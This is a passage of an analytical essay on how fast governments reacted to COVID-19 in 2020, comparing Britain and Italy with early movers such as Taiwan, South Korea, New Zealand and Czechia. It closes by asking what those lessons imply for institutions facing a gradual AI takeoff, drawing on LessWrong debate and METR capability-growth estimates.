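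The dispute also affects the inquiry's verdict, because evidence that strengthens one of its findings tends to weaken another. The finding that earlier advice might have made the lockdown unnecessary is easier to believe if measures short of a lockdown could bring R below 1, as Wood's work suggests. But the inquiry's figure of 23,000 comes from a model in which only lockdowns reliably brought R below 1. Both findings could still be true, since earlier advice would at least have slowed the epidemic.

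### The legal order and the change in behaviour

A simple calculation shows how much this dispute matters. Suppose infections doubled every three days until 16 March and halved every 11.5 days from 23 March, the rate at which London's hospital admissions fell during the lockdown. What happened in the week between is uncertain, so the table covers four possibilities. For each, it gives the share of first-wave infections England would have avoided if only the legal order had moved to 16 March, and the share it would have avoided if every change in behaviour had come a week earlier.

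| Infections from 16 to 23 March | Avoided if only the order came a week earlier | Avoided if every change came a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled every 3 days | 80% | 80% |
| Doubled every 7 days | 56% | 80% |
| Stayed level | 25% | 80% |
| Fell as fast as during lockdown | 0% | 80% |

The last column never changes because an epidemic that turns a week sooner follows the same course from a starting point one fifth as high, whether fear, advice or law turned it. The middle column depends on how well the advice of 16 March was working. If the advice had no effect, a week's delay in the legal order did as much harm as a week's delay in everything. If the advice held infections level, an order a week earlier would have avoided about a quarter of infections, equivalent to roughly 12,000 of the 48,600 deaths. The calculation ignores immunity and the separate course of the epidemic in care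 homes, so the percentages are only illustrative.

Wood's work puts England near the bottom of the table. If Wood is right, the inquiry's figure is too high as an estimate of the deaths caused by ordering the lockdown late. But the model simulated a late change in behaviour, and as an estimate of the deaths caused by that, the figure is plausible and may even be too low. Wood's results don't support the argument, sometimes made by critics of lockdowns, that the delay did not matter. If people's own caution and official advice could reverse the epidemic's growth in mid-March, then going without them for a week at the beginning of March led to a great many deaths.

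*Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, which models the German epidemic, also finds that a few days make a major difference in cases. It compares strict social distancing that starts on 16 March with the same measures five days earlier or later. Before any measures, each infectious person in the model passes on the virus at a rate of 0.41 a day and recovers at a rate of 0.12. Infections therefore grow at a rate of about 0.29 a day, or roughly fourfold in five days. Sudden and gradual changes in behaviour produce fairly similar case numbers in the model if they centre on the same day, so a population that becomes careful over two weeks can do about as well as one that obeys an order overnight.

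Private caution also mattered in the United States, where the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that most of the fall in consumer activity was voluntary and not caused by legal orders. But shopping is an imperfect proxy for infection, since people also catch the virus at work, in care homes and from their families. An order that barely changes how often people shop may still close an office or a school. "Voluntary" also covers people who stayed at home because officials had warned them to, so the finding is a reason to give stay-at-home orders less credit, but not necessarily to give governments less.

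It is less clear that people could have become cautious a week earlier on their own. People stay at home when they are frightened, and in early March the news in Britain was still mild. To change their habits by 9 March, the government would have had to persuade them before they could see the danger for themselves. Advice might have been enough, but nobody knows how many people would have followed it then. A legal order depends less on fear, so it may matter most early in an epidemic, but Britain had no plan for one in those weeks.

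## What the countries that acted earlier show

Other governments had the same public warnings as Britain and Italy, and some acted weeks sooner. Comparing Britain or Italy with them can help show whether an earlier response was feasible. This doesn't require modelling events that never happened, but it does require some judgement about whether the countries were similar enough for a fair comparison.

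The table sets four early movers beside Italy. It gives one early and serious measure for each country, and the deaths are official counts.

| Country | Measure in 2020 | Known cases at the time | Deaths by the end of June 2020 | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Ban on visitors from mainland China, 6 February | 16 | 7 | 0.3 |
| South Korea | Request to companies for a mass-produced test, 27 January | 4 | about 280 | 5 |
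| New Zealand | Lockdown, 25 March | 205 | 22 | 4 |
| Czechia | Lockdown, 16 March | about 300 | about 350 | 33 |
| Italy | Lockdown, 9 March | 7,375 | about 34,800 | 580 |

Italy locked down before New Zealand and Czechia, and Taiwan and South Korea never imposed a national lockdown in 2020. Ranking these five countries by lockdown date would put Italy first, even though it had by far the most deaths.

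### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers on 31 December, the day the WHO found the first public notice of the outbreak. In mid-January they sent two experts to Wuhan, so they soon knew slightly more than most governments. They activated a central command centre on 20 January, one day before Taiwan's first confirmed case, and stopped exports of face masks on 24 January. After banning visitors from mainland China, they extended the school holidays by two weeks but left most shops, offices and restaurants open.

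Taiwan built much of this system in response to SARS, which infected several hundred people there in 2003. The government set up a national command centre for epidemics the following year. In January 2020 ministers could therefore activate an existing plan, whereas British ministers had to devise one in March.

South Korea had four known cases when health officials asked more than 20 medical companies to produce a test quickly. The officials approved the first on 4 February. Two weeks later the virus got into a large church congregation in the city of Daegu, and known cases rose from 31 on 18 February to more than 3,000 by the end of the month. Thorough testing of the congregation explains some of that rise, but the outbreak was still large. The authorities tested widely, traced contacts and isolated patients, and by the end of April there were days with no new local infections.

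The tests were ready because of an earlier failure. In 2015 one traveller brought home MERS, another coronavirus disease, and the outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. The government then changed the law to let laboratories use new tests in an emergency before full approval, and to let contact tracers see phone location records.

### New Zealand and Czechia

New Zealand barred foreign travellers from mainland China on 3 February, more than three weeks before its first confirmed case. In mid-March it told everyone who arrived to isolate for two weeks, and on 19 March it closed the border to nearly all non-residents. It locked down on 25 March, two days after Britain.

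Britain had 6,650 known cases when it locked down, about 32 times as many as New Zealand had at its own lockdown, but only 2.4 times as many per head. Deaths are a better guide, because Britain was detecting only a minority of its infections by then. It had recorded 335 deaths. At the same rate per head, New Zealand would have had about 25, but it had none. New Zealand's response was late by the calendar but early relative to its epidemic, and by June it had eliminated local transmission.

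Czechia is the most useful comparison for the rest of Europe because it is landlocked, had open borders and had no serious experience of SARS. Its first three patients, confirmed on 1 March, had all come from northern Italy. The government closed schools on 11 March, declared a state of emergency the next day, shut most shops and restaurants on 14 March and locked down on 16 March. The lockdown came six days before the first Czech death, while the average European country locked down nine days after its first. From 19 March everyone had to cover their nose and mouth in public, which was very unusual in Europe at the time.

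### What Italy could have known

Italy had the least warning of any country in Europe. On 31 January, after two Chinese tourists in Rome tested positive, the government suspended flights from China and declared a state of emergency. Within about two days of discovering local spread in Lombardy, it had sealed off eleven towns with some 50,000 residents. It locked down the whole country 17 days after the discovery. Measured from that discovery, Italy's reaction looks about as fast as anyone could expect.

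The virus had been spreading undetected for weeks. According to *COVID-19* (2021), the report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which Helen Clark co-chaired, countries outside China at first tested only people who had symptoms and had recently travelled from Wuhan. If doctors test only travellers, they find infections only in travellers, and the results seem to confirm that nobody is catching the virus locally. Italian officials discovered the Lombardy outbreak after a doctor tested a patient who did not meet the criteria.

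Even Italy could have done somewhat better in February, because it could easily have adopted a better testing rule. But other European governments later had a warning that Italy had lacked, since they had seen hospitals fill up in a country like their own. Czechia locked down seven days after Italy and Britain fourteen, although Britain had several times as many known cases as Czechia when Italy locked down. The UK inquiry concluded that all four of the UK's governments should have begun to plan urgently once large numbers of Italians were dying, according to a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025), a strongly partisan outlet.

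### The lost month

When the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, China had reported more than 20,000 confirmed or suspected cases and 170 deaths, and the virus was spreading between people in at least four other countries. The WHO's emergency committee thought it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries found cases early, isolated them, traced their contacts and encouraged distancing in proportion to the risk. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found that only a minority of countries began a comprehensive response, a handful of them before they had a confirmed case. The panel called February "a lost month" because most other countries waited until March.

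The panel also criticised the timing of the alarm. It thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the declaration, and that the WHO could have told countries to assume human-to-human transmission until evidence showed otherwise. It also thought the international health regulations put more weight on what governments should not do than on what they should. For example, the committee recommended no travel restrictions, so Taiwan and New Zealand went beyond its advice when they closed their borders to travellers from China. But most governments did little for much of the 41 days between the declaration and the WHO's first use of the word "pandemic", so an alarm eight days earlier would have helped them only if they had responded to it.

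The measures available in February were cheap compared with a lockdown. A government could widen its testing rules, order tests, train contact tracers, plan restrictions that it might never need, and buy protective equipment. In early February the WHO's director-general warned that masks and protective suits would take four to six months to arrive. By March, manufacturers were about 40 per cent short of meeting the need, and by April 75 countries had imposed export controls on medical supplies.

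Britain neglected several of these steps. At a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Matt Hancock, who was health secretary in 2020, confirmed that neither testing nor contact tracing had the capacity to expand to industrial scale, so the government had to build both. Hallett said in her statement for the Inquiry that the weakness of the test and trace system became clear early on, but the four governments still did not take the necessary steps, which made a national lockdown more likely. The Inquiry attributed this failure partly to misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread, misplaced belief that the country was well prepared.

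The government's leaders also showed little sign of urgency. According to the inquiry's report, again as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, the Cabinet did not meet between 14 and 25 February, and the government's crisis committee did not meet between 19 and 26 February. Parliament was in recess and schools were on holiday. Johnson was at a country house and received no daily updates on the virus. The Lombardy outbreak came to light in the middle of this gap in meetings.

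The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response gave two reasons why most governments waited. They did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and while the consequences were uncertain, "wait and see" looked less costly than acting. A simple inequality shows why that second judgement was probably wrong. Preparing is worthwhile when

p × B > C

where p is the probability that the threat turns out to be serious, B is the harm that preparation would then prevent, and C is what the preparation costs. If C is a hundredth of B, a government should prepare as soon as p passes 1 per cent. By early February p was far higher than that. The same inequality gives a different answer for a lockdown, whose cost is enormous, so a minister could reasonably refuse to lock down in February and still have no excuse for failing to order tests.

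Governments had some reason to hesitate. In 2009 they had stockpiled supplies for a swine flu pandemic that turned out milder than they feared, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger. Buying early also helps one country partly at the expense of others. If every government had ordered masks on 1 February, there would still have been a shortage, though earlier orders might have persuaded manufacturers to expand sooner.

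The two inquiries that describe a lost month are not fully independent, because the British inquiry holds the panel's report among its documents and uses the same phrase. Both also judged February with hindsight. The countries that acted earlier are a better answer to that objection than either inquiry's wording, since South Korea asked for its tests in January without knowing how the pandemic would develop.

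### Prepared, isolated or lucky

The panel compared 28 countries chosen by their deaths per 100,000 people: the seven lowest, the seven highest and 14 in between. It then looked for what the successful ones had in common. A sample with so many extreme cases tends to exaggerate the contrast between success and failure, and a country that acted early and still did badly is easy to overlook. The panel concluded that early recognition and comprehensive action led to much better results, which is plausible, but the review can't show how much of the difference was due to timing.

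Preparation explains much of why these countries acted earlier. A member of the panel wrote in an opinion piece for CNN (2021) that successful responses often drew on lessons from SARS, MERS and Ebola, and that many of these countries already had systems that let them act quickly. The panel's report describes how Asian governments hit by SARS created clear chains of command and new central health agencies. On this view, Taiwan and South Korea were quick in 2020 because they had learned from being slow or overwhelmed before, which offers little help to countries facing a new kind of threat.

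But experience of SARS was neither necessary nor sufficient for acting early. New Zealand and Czechia acted early with almost none. Canada had more SARS cases than any other member of the OECD, but it did not respond to COVID-19 as Taiwan did, and it recorded about 8,600 deaths from the disease by the end of June 2020, or more than 220 per million people.

Geography helped too. New Zealand and Taiwan are islands, and South Korea is effectively one because its only land border is closed. Islands can screen everyone who arrives, which Czechia could not easily do. Yet Britain is also an island and made little use of that advantage. Vietnam has a long land border with China but recorded no COVID-19 death until the end of July 2020. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China, on 13 January, and still kept its first wave small. Poorer countries may have missed some deaths, but an epidemic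 on the scale of Italy's would have been hard to overlook. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded that "leadership and competence have counted more than cash", and Vietnam and Thailand fit that conclusion well.

Luck is harder to rule out. The virus spread in Lombardy before anyone was looking for it, while Czechia's first known patients arrived a week after Italy had raised the alarm. Several of Czechia's neighbours, including Slovakia and Poland, also had mild first waves, which suggests the whole region benefited from a later start. South Korea is the best evidence that luck isn't the full explanation, because it had one of the largest early outbreaks outside China and still brought it under control.

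Czechia had few deaths in the first wave, but by the middle of 2021 its death rate was one of the highest in the world. At the end of June 2020, people in Prague celebrated the end of the crisis with a public dinner at a long table on Charles Bridge. In August the health minister announced that masks would return in September, then withdrew most of the plan within days. Cases soared in the autumn. By the middle of 2021 the country had recorded about 30,000 deaths, only about 1 per cent of them from the first wave.

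The Czech government was among the quickest in Europe to react in March and among the slowest in September, even though it had the same prime minister and knew more about the virus by then. Its early lockdown gave it about six months, which it largely failed to use. A fast first reaction is therefore weak evidence that a government is generally competent, though this does not make the lockdown a mistake. Italy's example in March was probably a better guide for the Czechs than their own success was by September.

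The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response noted that some countries achieved lasting success even though they acted later, with coordinated responses they adapted as they learned. But it said that late contact tracing often failed once the virus was widespread.

### The spread between governments

In an online discussion about whether governments would respond sensibly to dangerous AI, one participant pointed to the differences between countries' responses to COVID-19. The participant estimated that a good early response was only one to two standard deviations from the median. Taiwan was the participant's model, and Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland were other countries that did mostly sensible things early. If ordinary governments could do this, a bad response was not inevitable.

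Nobody has measured the quality of responses on a scale that would support the figure, so it is best read as a guess about how common good responses were. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 16 per cent of cases lie at least one standard deviation above the median and about 2 per cent at least two. Among some 195 countries, that would be between 4 and 31 governments. This is roughly consistent with the panel's finding that a minority acted after 30 January and only a handful before their first case. But we can't infer from the number of governments that succeeded how hard it would have been for the others to do the same.

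A sceptic in the discussion replied that good responses might depend on things that will be missing next time, such as experience of SARS. The first participant thought other factors mattered too, including technological capacity, a government's ability to do many things quickly, and whether someone who understood the problem well was advising politicians when they panicked. The last factor is partly chance and could differ between two countries with very similar institutions. Another critic argued that Australia's early strictness was right only by accident, because the government kept its restrictions long after they had stopped making sense. Others who had lived there disagreed strongly. Still, the criticism is a fair one to raise about any early mover, because a government that always favours strict measures will look wise whenever they happen to be needed.

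The participant who offered the estimate also said that the typical government meets a novel crisis by copying others. Sebhatu and colleagues' study of the OECD countries supports this. Copying makes the median response depend heavily on which countries governments are watching. European governments could have copied South Korea's testing in February, but most waited and copied Italy's lockdown in March, by which time testing, the cheaper policy, was much harder to carry out.

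Institutions varied too much in speed to be judged as a group. The early movers show that governments could have reacted in time, but the typical government failed to do so in February. Speed varied even within Britain. The government locked down late, yet by June 2020 the country's Recovery trial had shown that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, was an effective treatment. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which governments and charities launched in 2017 after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, was sponsoring its first COVID-19 vaccine candidates by about 20 January, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases.

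A country could protect itself alone, as New Zealand did by closing its border while other governments failed. Preventing the pandemic was a different task, because a few large uncontrolled outbreaks were enough to keep the virus circulating. The panel nevertheless concluded that the pandemic had been preventable. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021), it based this on the low death tolls in several countries that acted immediately after 30 January. Those death tolls show that national protection was feasible. To stop the virus everywhere, governments with far weaker health systems and no memory of SARS would have had to do nearly as well, and a handful of successes can't show that they would have.

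## The objection that governments moved too fast to decide well

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, faults governments for acting rashly, whereas the inquiries mostly fault them for acting late. Macedo and Lee argue that governments, influenced by the lockdown of Wuhan, departed from their own pandemic plans, copied one another and did not adequately consider the harm lockdowns could do. If they are right, a short reaction time in March 2020 counts against institutions, because it shows how quickly they gave up advice that experts had prepared before the pandemic.

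### What the plans advised

Macedo and Lee rely heavily on two reviews from 2019. The WHO reviewed non-pharmaceutical interventions (measures other than drugs and vaccines, such as masks and closing schools or businesses) that November, weeks before the first reports from Wuhan. Lee says in Brangham and Fecteau's *Authors of ‘In Covid’s Wake’ on their criticism* that the WHO found poor evidence for every one of them. Macedo says in Grossmann's *How policymakers and experts failed the COVID test* (2025) that researchers at Johns Hopkins University had reached much the same view that summer and stressed that closures would certainly be costly. A minister who read both reviews would have expected closures to be costly and been unsure whether they would work.

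According to Macedo, the planners also warned that officials would be tempted to impose strict measures to show that they were in charge, and urged experts to be frank with the public about how thin the evidence was. In Britain, however, the government's behavioural science group recommended on 22 March 2020, the day before the lockdown, raising "the perceived level of personal threat" among complacent people with "hard hitting emotional messaging". Wood and colleagues, who quote the document, object that it proposed to distort people's sense of a medical risk.

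The book also draws on D. A. Henderson, an epidemiologist who thought communities cope best with an epidemic when it disrupts their normal life least. A sympathetic review from the Cato Institute presents this as the settled view before 2020.

Experts had disagreed about non-pharmaceutical interventions for over a decade before March 2020. Wendy Parmet, a professor of health law, points out in *Reflections and Revisionism* (2026) that the pandemic plans of George W. Bush's administration called for them, as Macedo and Lee acknowledge. Macedo says that mathematical modellers influenced those plans, and that Neil Ferguson was involved from the start. In 2007, the CDC advised beginning measures at the first confirmed local outbreak. Governments therefore moved from one side of an existing argument to the other in March 2020, which was still a sudden change but is less damning than abandoning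 a consensus.

Weak evidence for a measure also doesn't show that the measure fails. Few researchers had been able to test school closures during a severe pandemic. The WHO's review was also about influenza, which passes from one person to the next faster than COVID-19 and so leaves less time to interrupt it. Macedo and Lee make a stronger point when they write that the restrictions were "more sweeping and disruptive" than anything in earlier Western plans (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books), since ordering a whole country to stay at home goes much further than closing schools.

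### From Wuhan to Washington

A WHO mission of 25 experts visited China from 16 to 24 February and wrote a glowing report on the lockdowns there. Macedo and Lee doubt that the experts learned enough in such a short time. One leader of the mission said that nobody was forcing the people of Wuhan to cooperate, although news reports earlier that month had shown residents being welded into their apartment buildings.

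Italy's lockdown then showed other governments that citizens of a Western democracy would put up with one. On 16 March Imperial College published a projection of 2.2 million American deaths by August if the United States did little. Deborah Birx and Anthony Fauci, two of the White House's leading health advisers, showed it to President Trump that day. At a press conference just afterwards, the White House recommended closing schools and businesses in states where the virus was spreading. Three days later California ordered its residents to stay at home. Eventually 43 governors issued such orders, the last about three weeks after California's.

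Macedo names several experts who objected in March, including Michael Osterholm and Tom Frieden, a former director of the CDC. Italian data had shown by 13 March that the virus mainly killed old people, so some of the dissenters wanted to protect the vulnerable and leave most of society open. Macedo claims only that governments should have debated this policy properly, not that it would certainly have worked. Parmet doubts that the policy was practical, because about 176 million Americans, more than half the population, had at least one condition that put them at high risk. Her objection is strong against the policy but weaker against debating it, since a debate could have raised this problem.

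Macedo and Lee also use an open letter of 2 March, signed by hundreds of American scholars, to show how fast opinion changed. The signatories described mandatory quarantines and regional lockdowns as hard to implement and costly to society, especially to the most vulnerable. Parmet, who helped write the letter, replies that she and her colleagues feared measures aimed at particular groups, such as people of Chinese origin, and did not oppose restrictions that applied to everyone. That explains the remarks about quarantine quite well, but a regional lockdown applies to everyone in the region. The signatories also asked governments to protect people from losing their jobs wherever measures were mandatory. So some of the experts who later supported restrictions had already publicly described their costs in early March.

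It is harder to establish whether anyone with power weighed those costs. Francis Collins, who headed the US National Institutes of Health in 2020, said three years later that public health officials focus narrowly on saving a life and think "it doesn't matter what else happens". Parmet suggests that epidemiologists who left social costs to others may have been staying within their expertise. That is a reasonable defence, but it means someone else had to weigh the costs.

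Economists assessed some of the costs, though late. The Cato Institute's reviewer corrects the book's claim that nobody modelled the costs of the policies, citing a June 2020 article in which he and a colleague surveyed such research. In a poll dated 27 March, about 80 per cent of a group of prominent economists agreed, and none disagreed, that abandoning severe lockdowns while infections could easily resurge would do more economic damage than keeping them. The article and the poll both came after the decision, and the poll asked about ending a lockdown too soon, not whether to start one.

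Norwegians decided in a similar way to Americans. Ministers and officials gave little thought in March to whether Norway's lockdown was proportionate, and none of the main participants could later say exactly who made the decision, when or where.

### No plan for the way out

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry supports a good part of the objection that governments moved too fast to decide well, though it is better known for finding that Britain acted late. It found that all four UK governments entered lockdown without a strategy for when or how to leave it.

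This was a serious gap, because a lockdown holds R below 1 only while it lasts. Before the British measures, R was about 2.8. If a tenth of the population had become immune and everyone else had gone back to normal, R would have returned to about 2.5. A government therefore has to know what it will do with the time a lockdown gives it. If it only wants to protect hospitals, it can reopen once they have room, but it must expect to close again. If it wants contact tracers to take over, it has to reduce infections to a number they can handle and have enough tracers trained by then. The inquiry found that the government never gave SAGE clearly stated objectives, which limited the usefulness of its advice.

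The inquiry also found that the governments did not examine the wider effects of a lockdown seriously enough, including what closing schools would do to children's education and health. Older people, disabled people and some ethnic minorities were more likely to die of COVID-19, and the restrictions harmed vulnerable groups as well. The harm was foreseeable, but officials did not adequately consider it. The "Stay At Home" campaign persuaded people to comply, but its message was so simple that it risked keeping people at home when they needed medical help.

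Haste explains only part of this, since the inquiry says officials had neglected the same harms in their pandemic planning, when nobody was rushing them. More time in March might have led to a better decision, but only if someone had used it to ask the questions that planners had failed to ask earlier.

The inquiry nevertheless defends the decision to lock down on 23 March. It argues that delay had by then removed the milder options, and that the loss of life without a lockdown would have been unacceptable. According to Civil Service World, the inquiry concluded that a lockdown was unavoidable by the time anyone first considered one.

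This is a good reply to people who think ministers should have refused to lock down, though its strength depends partly on whether infections were still rising by then, which Wood disputes. The reply doesn't address the complaint about how ministers decided, because they can make the right choice and still fail to ask how it will end or whom it will hurt.

### Whether the cost matters for judging speed

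If lockdowns did more harm than good, it seems odd to criticise a government for imposing one late. In their well-known paper *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns on COVID-19 Mortality* (2022), the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke pooled the results of earlier statistical studies. From the studies that used the Oxford stringency index, they calculated that lockdowns in Europe and the United States in spring 2020 had reduced COVID-19 deaths by only 0.2 per cent on average, compared with a policy of recommendations alone.

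Critics object mainly to the definition of a lockdown, which covers any compulsory measure, even a mask rule. The economists also excluded epidemiological models and studies that only compared early lockdowns with late ones, so their figure is little use for estimating the harm of a week's delay. Because the figure compares law with advice, it is also not a defence of a government that was late with both.

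Wood and colleagues estimate the cost per year of life saved. They subtract the deaths that actually occurred from the half a million British deaths that Imperial College had projected under minimal measures, which gives at most about 300,000 lives saved. At ten years of life each, that is 3 million years. They put the cost at £1 trillion in extra borrowing and lost economic activity, or about £333,000 per year of life, compared with the maximum of £30,000 that the body that approves medicines for the National Health Service normally pays.

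The sum is a useful reminder of how large the costs were, but it attributes the whole economic loss to the measures. Frightened people would have stopped going to restaurants anyway, and Wood and colleagues accept that some of the damage would have happened under any response. If Arnold and colleagues are right that acting a week earlier could have roughly halved the time in full lockdown, starting late also caused part of the loss.

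Comparing American states can't settle much about speed, because most of them locked down within the same three weeks. They differed mainly in how long they stayed closed, about 30 days on average under Republicans and 73 under Democrats. Lee says that total COVID-19 mortality did not differ between stricter and laxer states by the time vaccines arrived, though she accepts that this doesn't show the measures failed. Parmet objects that the virus crosses state lines and that the comparison doesn't account for how well people complied. She also cites two later studies, one of them a systematic review, that found benefits from restrictions.

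### Late to start and hasty to finish

Both sides could avoid a good deal of confusion by separating the time until a decision from the time spent deliberating:

reaction time = time before deliberation starts + time spent deliberating

A government can be both late and hasty. It is late if its total response time is long compared with the doubling time of the threat, and hasty if it spends little time deliberating relative to the size of the decision.

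Britain was slow to start deliberating and then quick to decide. It locked down 53 days after the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. If serious deliberation about a lockdown began around 13 March, when the existing approach was clearly failing, 43 of those days had already passed and the decision took the remaining 10. The table compares this with a government that began considering a lockdown on 30 January and imposed one on 16 March.

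| | Days before deliberation | Days of deliberation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain in 2020 | 43 | 10 | 53 |
| Deliberation from 30 January, lockdown on 16 March | 0 | 46 | 46 |

The second government acts a week sooner and still has more than four times as long to think. It could ask in February how closing schools would affect poor children, and under what conditions the schools would reopen. The split between 43 and 10 days is rough, since British scientists discussed the virus throughout February, but moving the start of deliberation by a few days would not change the comparison much.

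The time for longer discussion was early February, when an extra week would have used little more than officials' time. By March, another week of discussion could have let infections grow as much as fivefold. Macedo and Lee are right that ministers had too little time to decide well, but that was mostly because of the weeks of inaction that the inquiry condemns.

Planning lets a government deliberate before an emergency begins. Taiwan could act within days in January 2020 without being hasty because it had worked out much of its response after SARS. But a plan helps only if it suits the threat. Britain kept to its approach of slowing the virus until 13 March, which was too long by the inquiry's account.

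A government that has to decide in a hurry can correct itself afterwards. Lee found little sign of this in the United States, where the states that began with stricter rules stayed stricter and showed little interest in results from places with different rules. Britain eased most of England's restrictions on 4 July, 103 days after the lockdown began, despite advice that this was risky. The four governments had still planned very little for a second wave. Lack of time can excuse the missing exit strategy on 23 March, but by summer the governments had had time to plan for the autumn.

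## Which measure of speed carries over to a gradual AI takeoff

Krakovna and Shah largely agreed on what happened in 2020 but drew different lessons for AI from it. Krakovna focused on how much warning governments wasted, while Shah focused on how few weeks they needed to act. Both observations are accurate, so they disagree about which measure of speed applies to a takeoff that lasts years.

### What governments did with their warning

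People who find a slow takeoff reassuring expect institutions to learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna argued that the pandemic offered all three advantages and most institutions wasted them.

Health officials learned useful lessons from SARS but failed to adapt them to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Krakovna expects a similar difficulty with AI, because general AI may differ from weaker systems in ways that make the old safeguards fail. Her description of the pandemic response fits Europe better than East Asia, where Taiwan and South Korea had learned a good deal from earlier outbreaks.

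Western countries had at least a month to stock up on protective equipment and build testing capacity while the virus spread in China, and experts had predicted a coronavirus outbreak for years. Krakovna was most troubled that governments had neglected cheap precautions against a familiar danger. If they won't buy masks against an infectious disease, they seem unlikely to pay for protection against a harm that nobody has seen yet.

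People were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020, so anyone who wanted to act in time had to do so before there was a consensus, and risked looking hysterical. Krakovna thinks this problem may be worse with AI, because many people stop counting a skill as real AI once a machine masters it, and they could go on doing so until general AI arrives.

A later comment under the post discusses the Alpha and Omicron variants. Britain delayed locking down against Alpha because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas", and several countries banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading there. But governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, so practice seems to help, at least when the new threat closely resembles the last one.

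### Shah's replies

Shah agreed that the response to COVID-19 could have been better, but he thought AI differed from the pandemic in how new its problems would be, how long people would have to decide, and whether they could prevent the danger altogether. The Alignment Newsletter carried a short version of his reply, and the full version is in his comment under Krakovna's post.

He argued that the pandemic had raised problems with no recent precedent. A country short of masks would normally buy them from a country without an epidemic, but that doesn't work when every country has one. With AI, he expected the effects of misalignment to grow much worse as systems became more powerful, but the causes to stay much the same, so researchers could study those causes in weaker systems.

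He counted two months for the pandemic, from mid-January to mid-March, and expected a slow takeoff to allow several years. He also argued that people can learn from the failures of weak AI systems and avoid deploying dangerous strong ones, whereas nobody can stop new diseases from ever emerging.

Raemon, another LessWrong user, challenged the argument from novelty. Raemon thought the main failures of 2020 involved straightforward problems that people already understood, and cited the success of some countries as evidence. Shah agreed and edited his comment to acknowledge that novelty could not account for the failure, because governments had failed even at known problems. He kept his other two replies. Krakovna also noted that anyone who expected a respiratory pandemic could have foreseen a shortage of masks.

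She also disputed the reply about prevention, because governments can limit contact with wild animals and make laboratories safer. Shah answered that such steps make pandemics less likely but can't eliminate them. He is right that AI offers more scope for prevention, because companies decide whether to build and release a system. But prevention means acting on a danger before it does serious harm, and most governments did that badly before 2020.

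Shah's reply about time seems the strongest of the three, although his own caveat weakens it. He thought AI would probably not produce a specific crisis that sped up institutions' decisions, and that any warning signs might not lead to action against the most serious risks. The two months he cites were a crisis response. Britain had 17 years between SARS and COVID-19, without a crisis of that kind, and never planned for a lockdown. If a slow takeoff brings no crisis, those 17 years are better evidence than the two months of how institutions would behave.

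### The pandemic as a fast takeoff

Another commenter argued that a pandemic looks more like a fast takeoff than a slow one. The virus was absent from human life until the end of 2019 and then suddenly mattered everywhere, much as a very powerful AI would in a fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, AI would already be doing a great deal of economic work before anything drastic happened.

The commenter also thought that the effects of AI would be easier to see than those of COVID-19, much as everyone who goes outside knows that cars exist. It took months of careful data analysis to establish that COVID-19 was worse than seasonal flu, most people did not see it affecting those around them, and it mainly killed the old. On this view, the threat that governments failed to recognize in 2020 was harder to see than a slow takeoff would be.

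A third participant replied that there had been warnings, both from the swine flu, bird flu and Ebola outbreaks of the previous two decades and from prominent people such as Bill Gates. Krakovna agreed, though she accepted that epidemics do not become steadily more severe, whereas AI systems would probably become steadily more capable.

She then distinguished medium takeoffs from slow ones, which resolves much of the dispute. She had begun her post with a "medium" takeoff in mind, one that lasts months. The response in 2020, after the threat had become apparent, is most relevant to a medium takeoff. For a slow takeoff, the relevant evidence is how ready countries were for a coronavirus before 2020.

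For a gradual AI takeoff, readiness seems to me a better measure than reaction speed. We can learn little about a takeoff that lasts a decade from the ten weeks between the first reports of the virus and Italy's lockdown. What each country did between 2003 and 2019 is more useful. Taiwan and South Korea used those years to prepare, while Britain had the wrong pandemic plan. Governments differed even more in readiness than in how quickly they reacted in March 2020.

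Krakovna was less convinced that visible effects would produce agreement. She expected that even if every home had a general-purpose robot, some people would say that theirs was not trying to take over the world, so the fears must be overblown. The visible effects of a home robot would not show people what a much more powerful AI would do.

The same issue of the Alignment Newsletter summarises a post by Aryeh Englander that separates the rate of AI progress from the time until advanced AI arrives. AI could take decades to become powerful and still pass through the last and most dangerous stage in months. In that case, the record on readiness applies to the decades of development and the record on crisis response applies to the final months.

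### Ten weeks in AI doublings

The benchmarks used for 2020 support different conclusions about AI. Governments closed far more of public life than American cities had in 1918, which shows that institutions can go well beyond precedent, but not that they'll do so in time. The failed forecasts on LessWrong are a reason to distrust confident predictions that nobody will react to AI. Taiwan shows that a competent government can act early, though closing a border protects an island from a virus more reliably than it would protect a country from AI systems built elsewhere.

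Comparing the reaction with the growth of the threat allows a calculation, but it requires a doubling time for AI. The usual source is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. To estimate it, METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3 model.

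Later estimates show faster growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Another common figure is about four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, gives that figure for METR's well-known chart.

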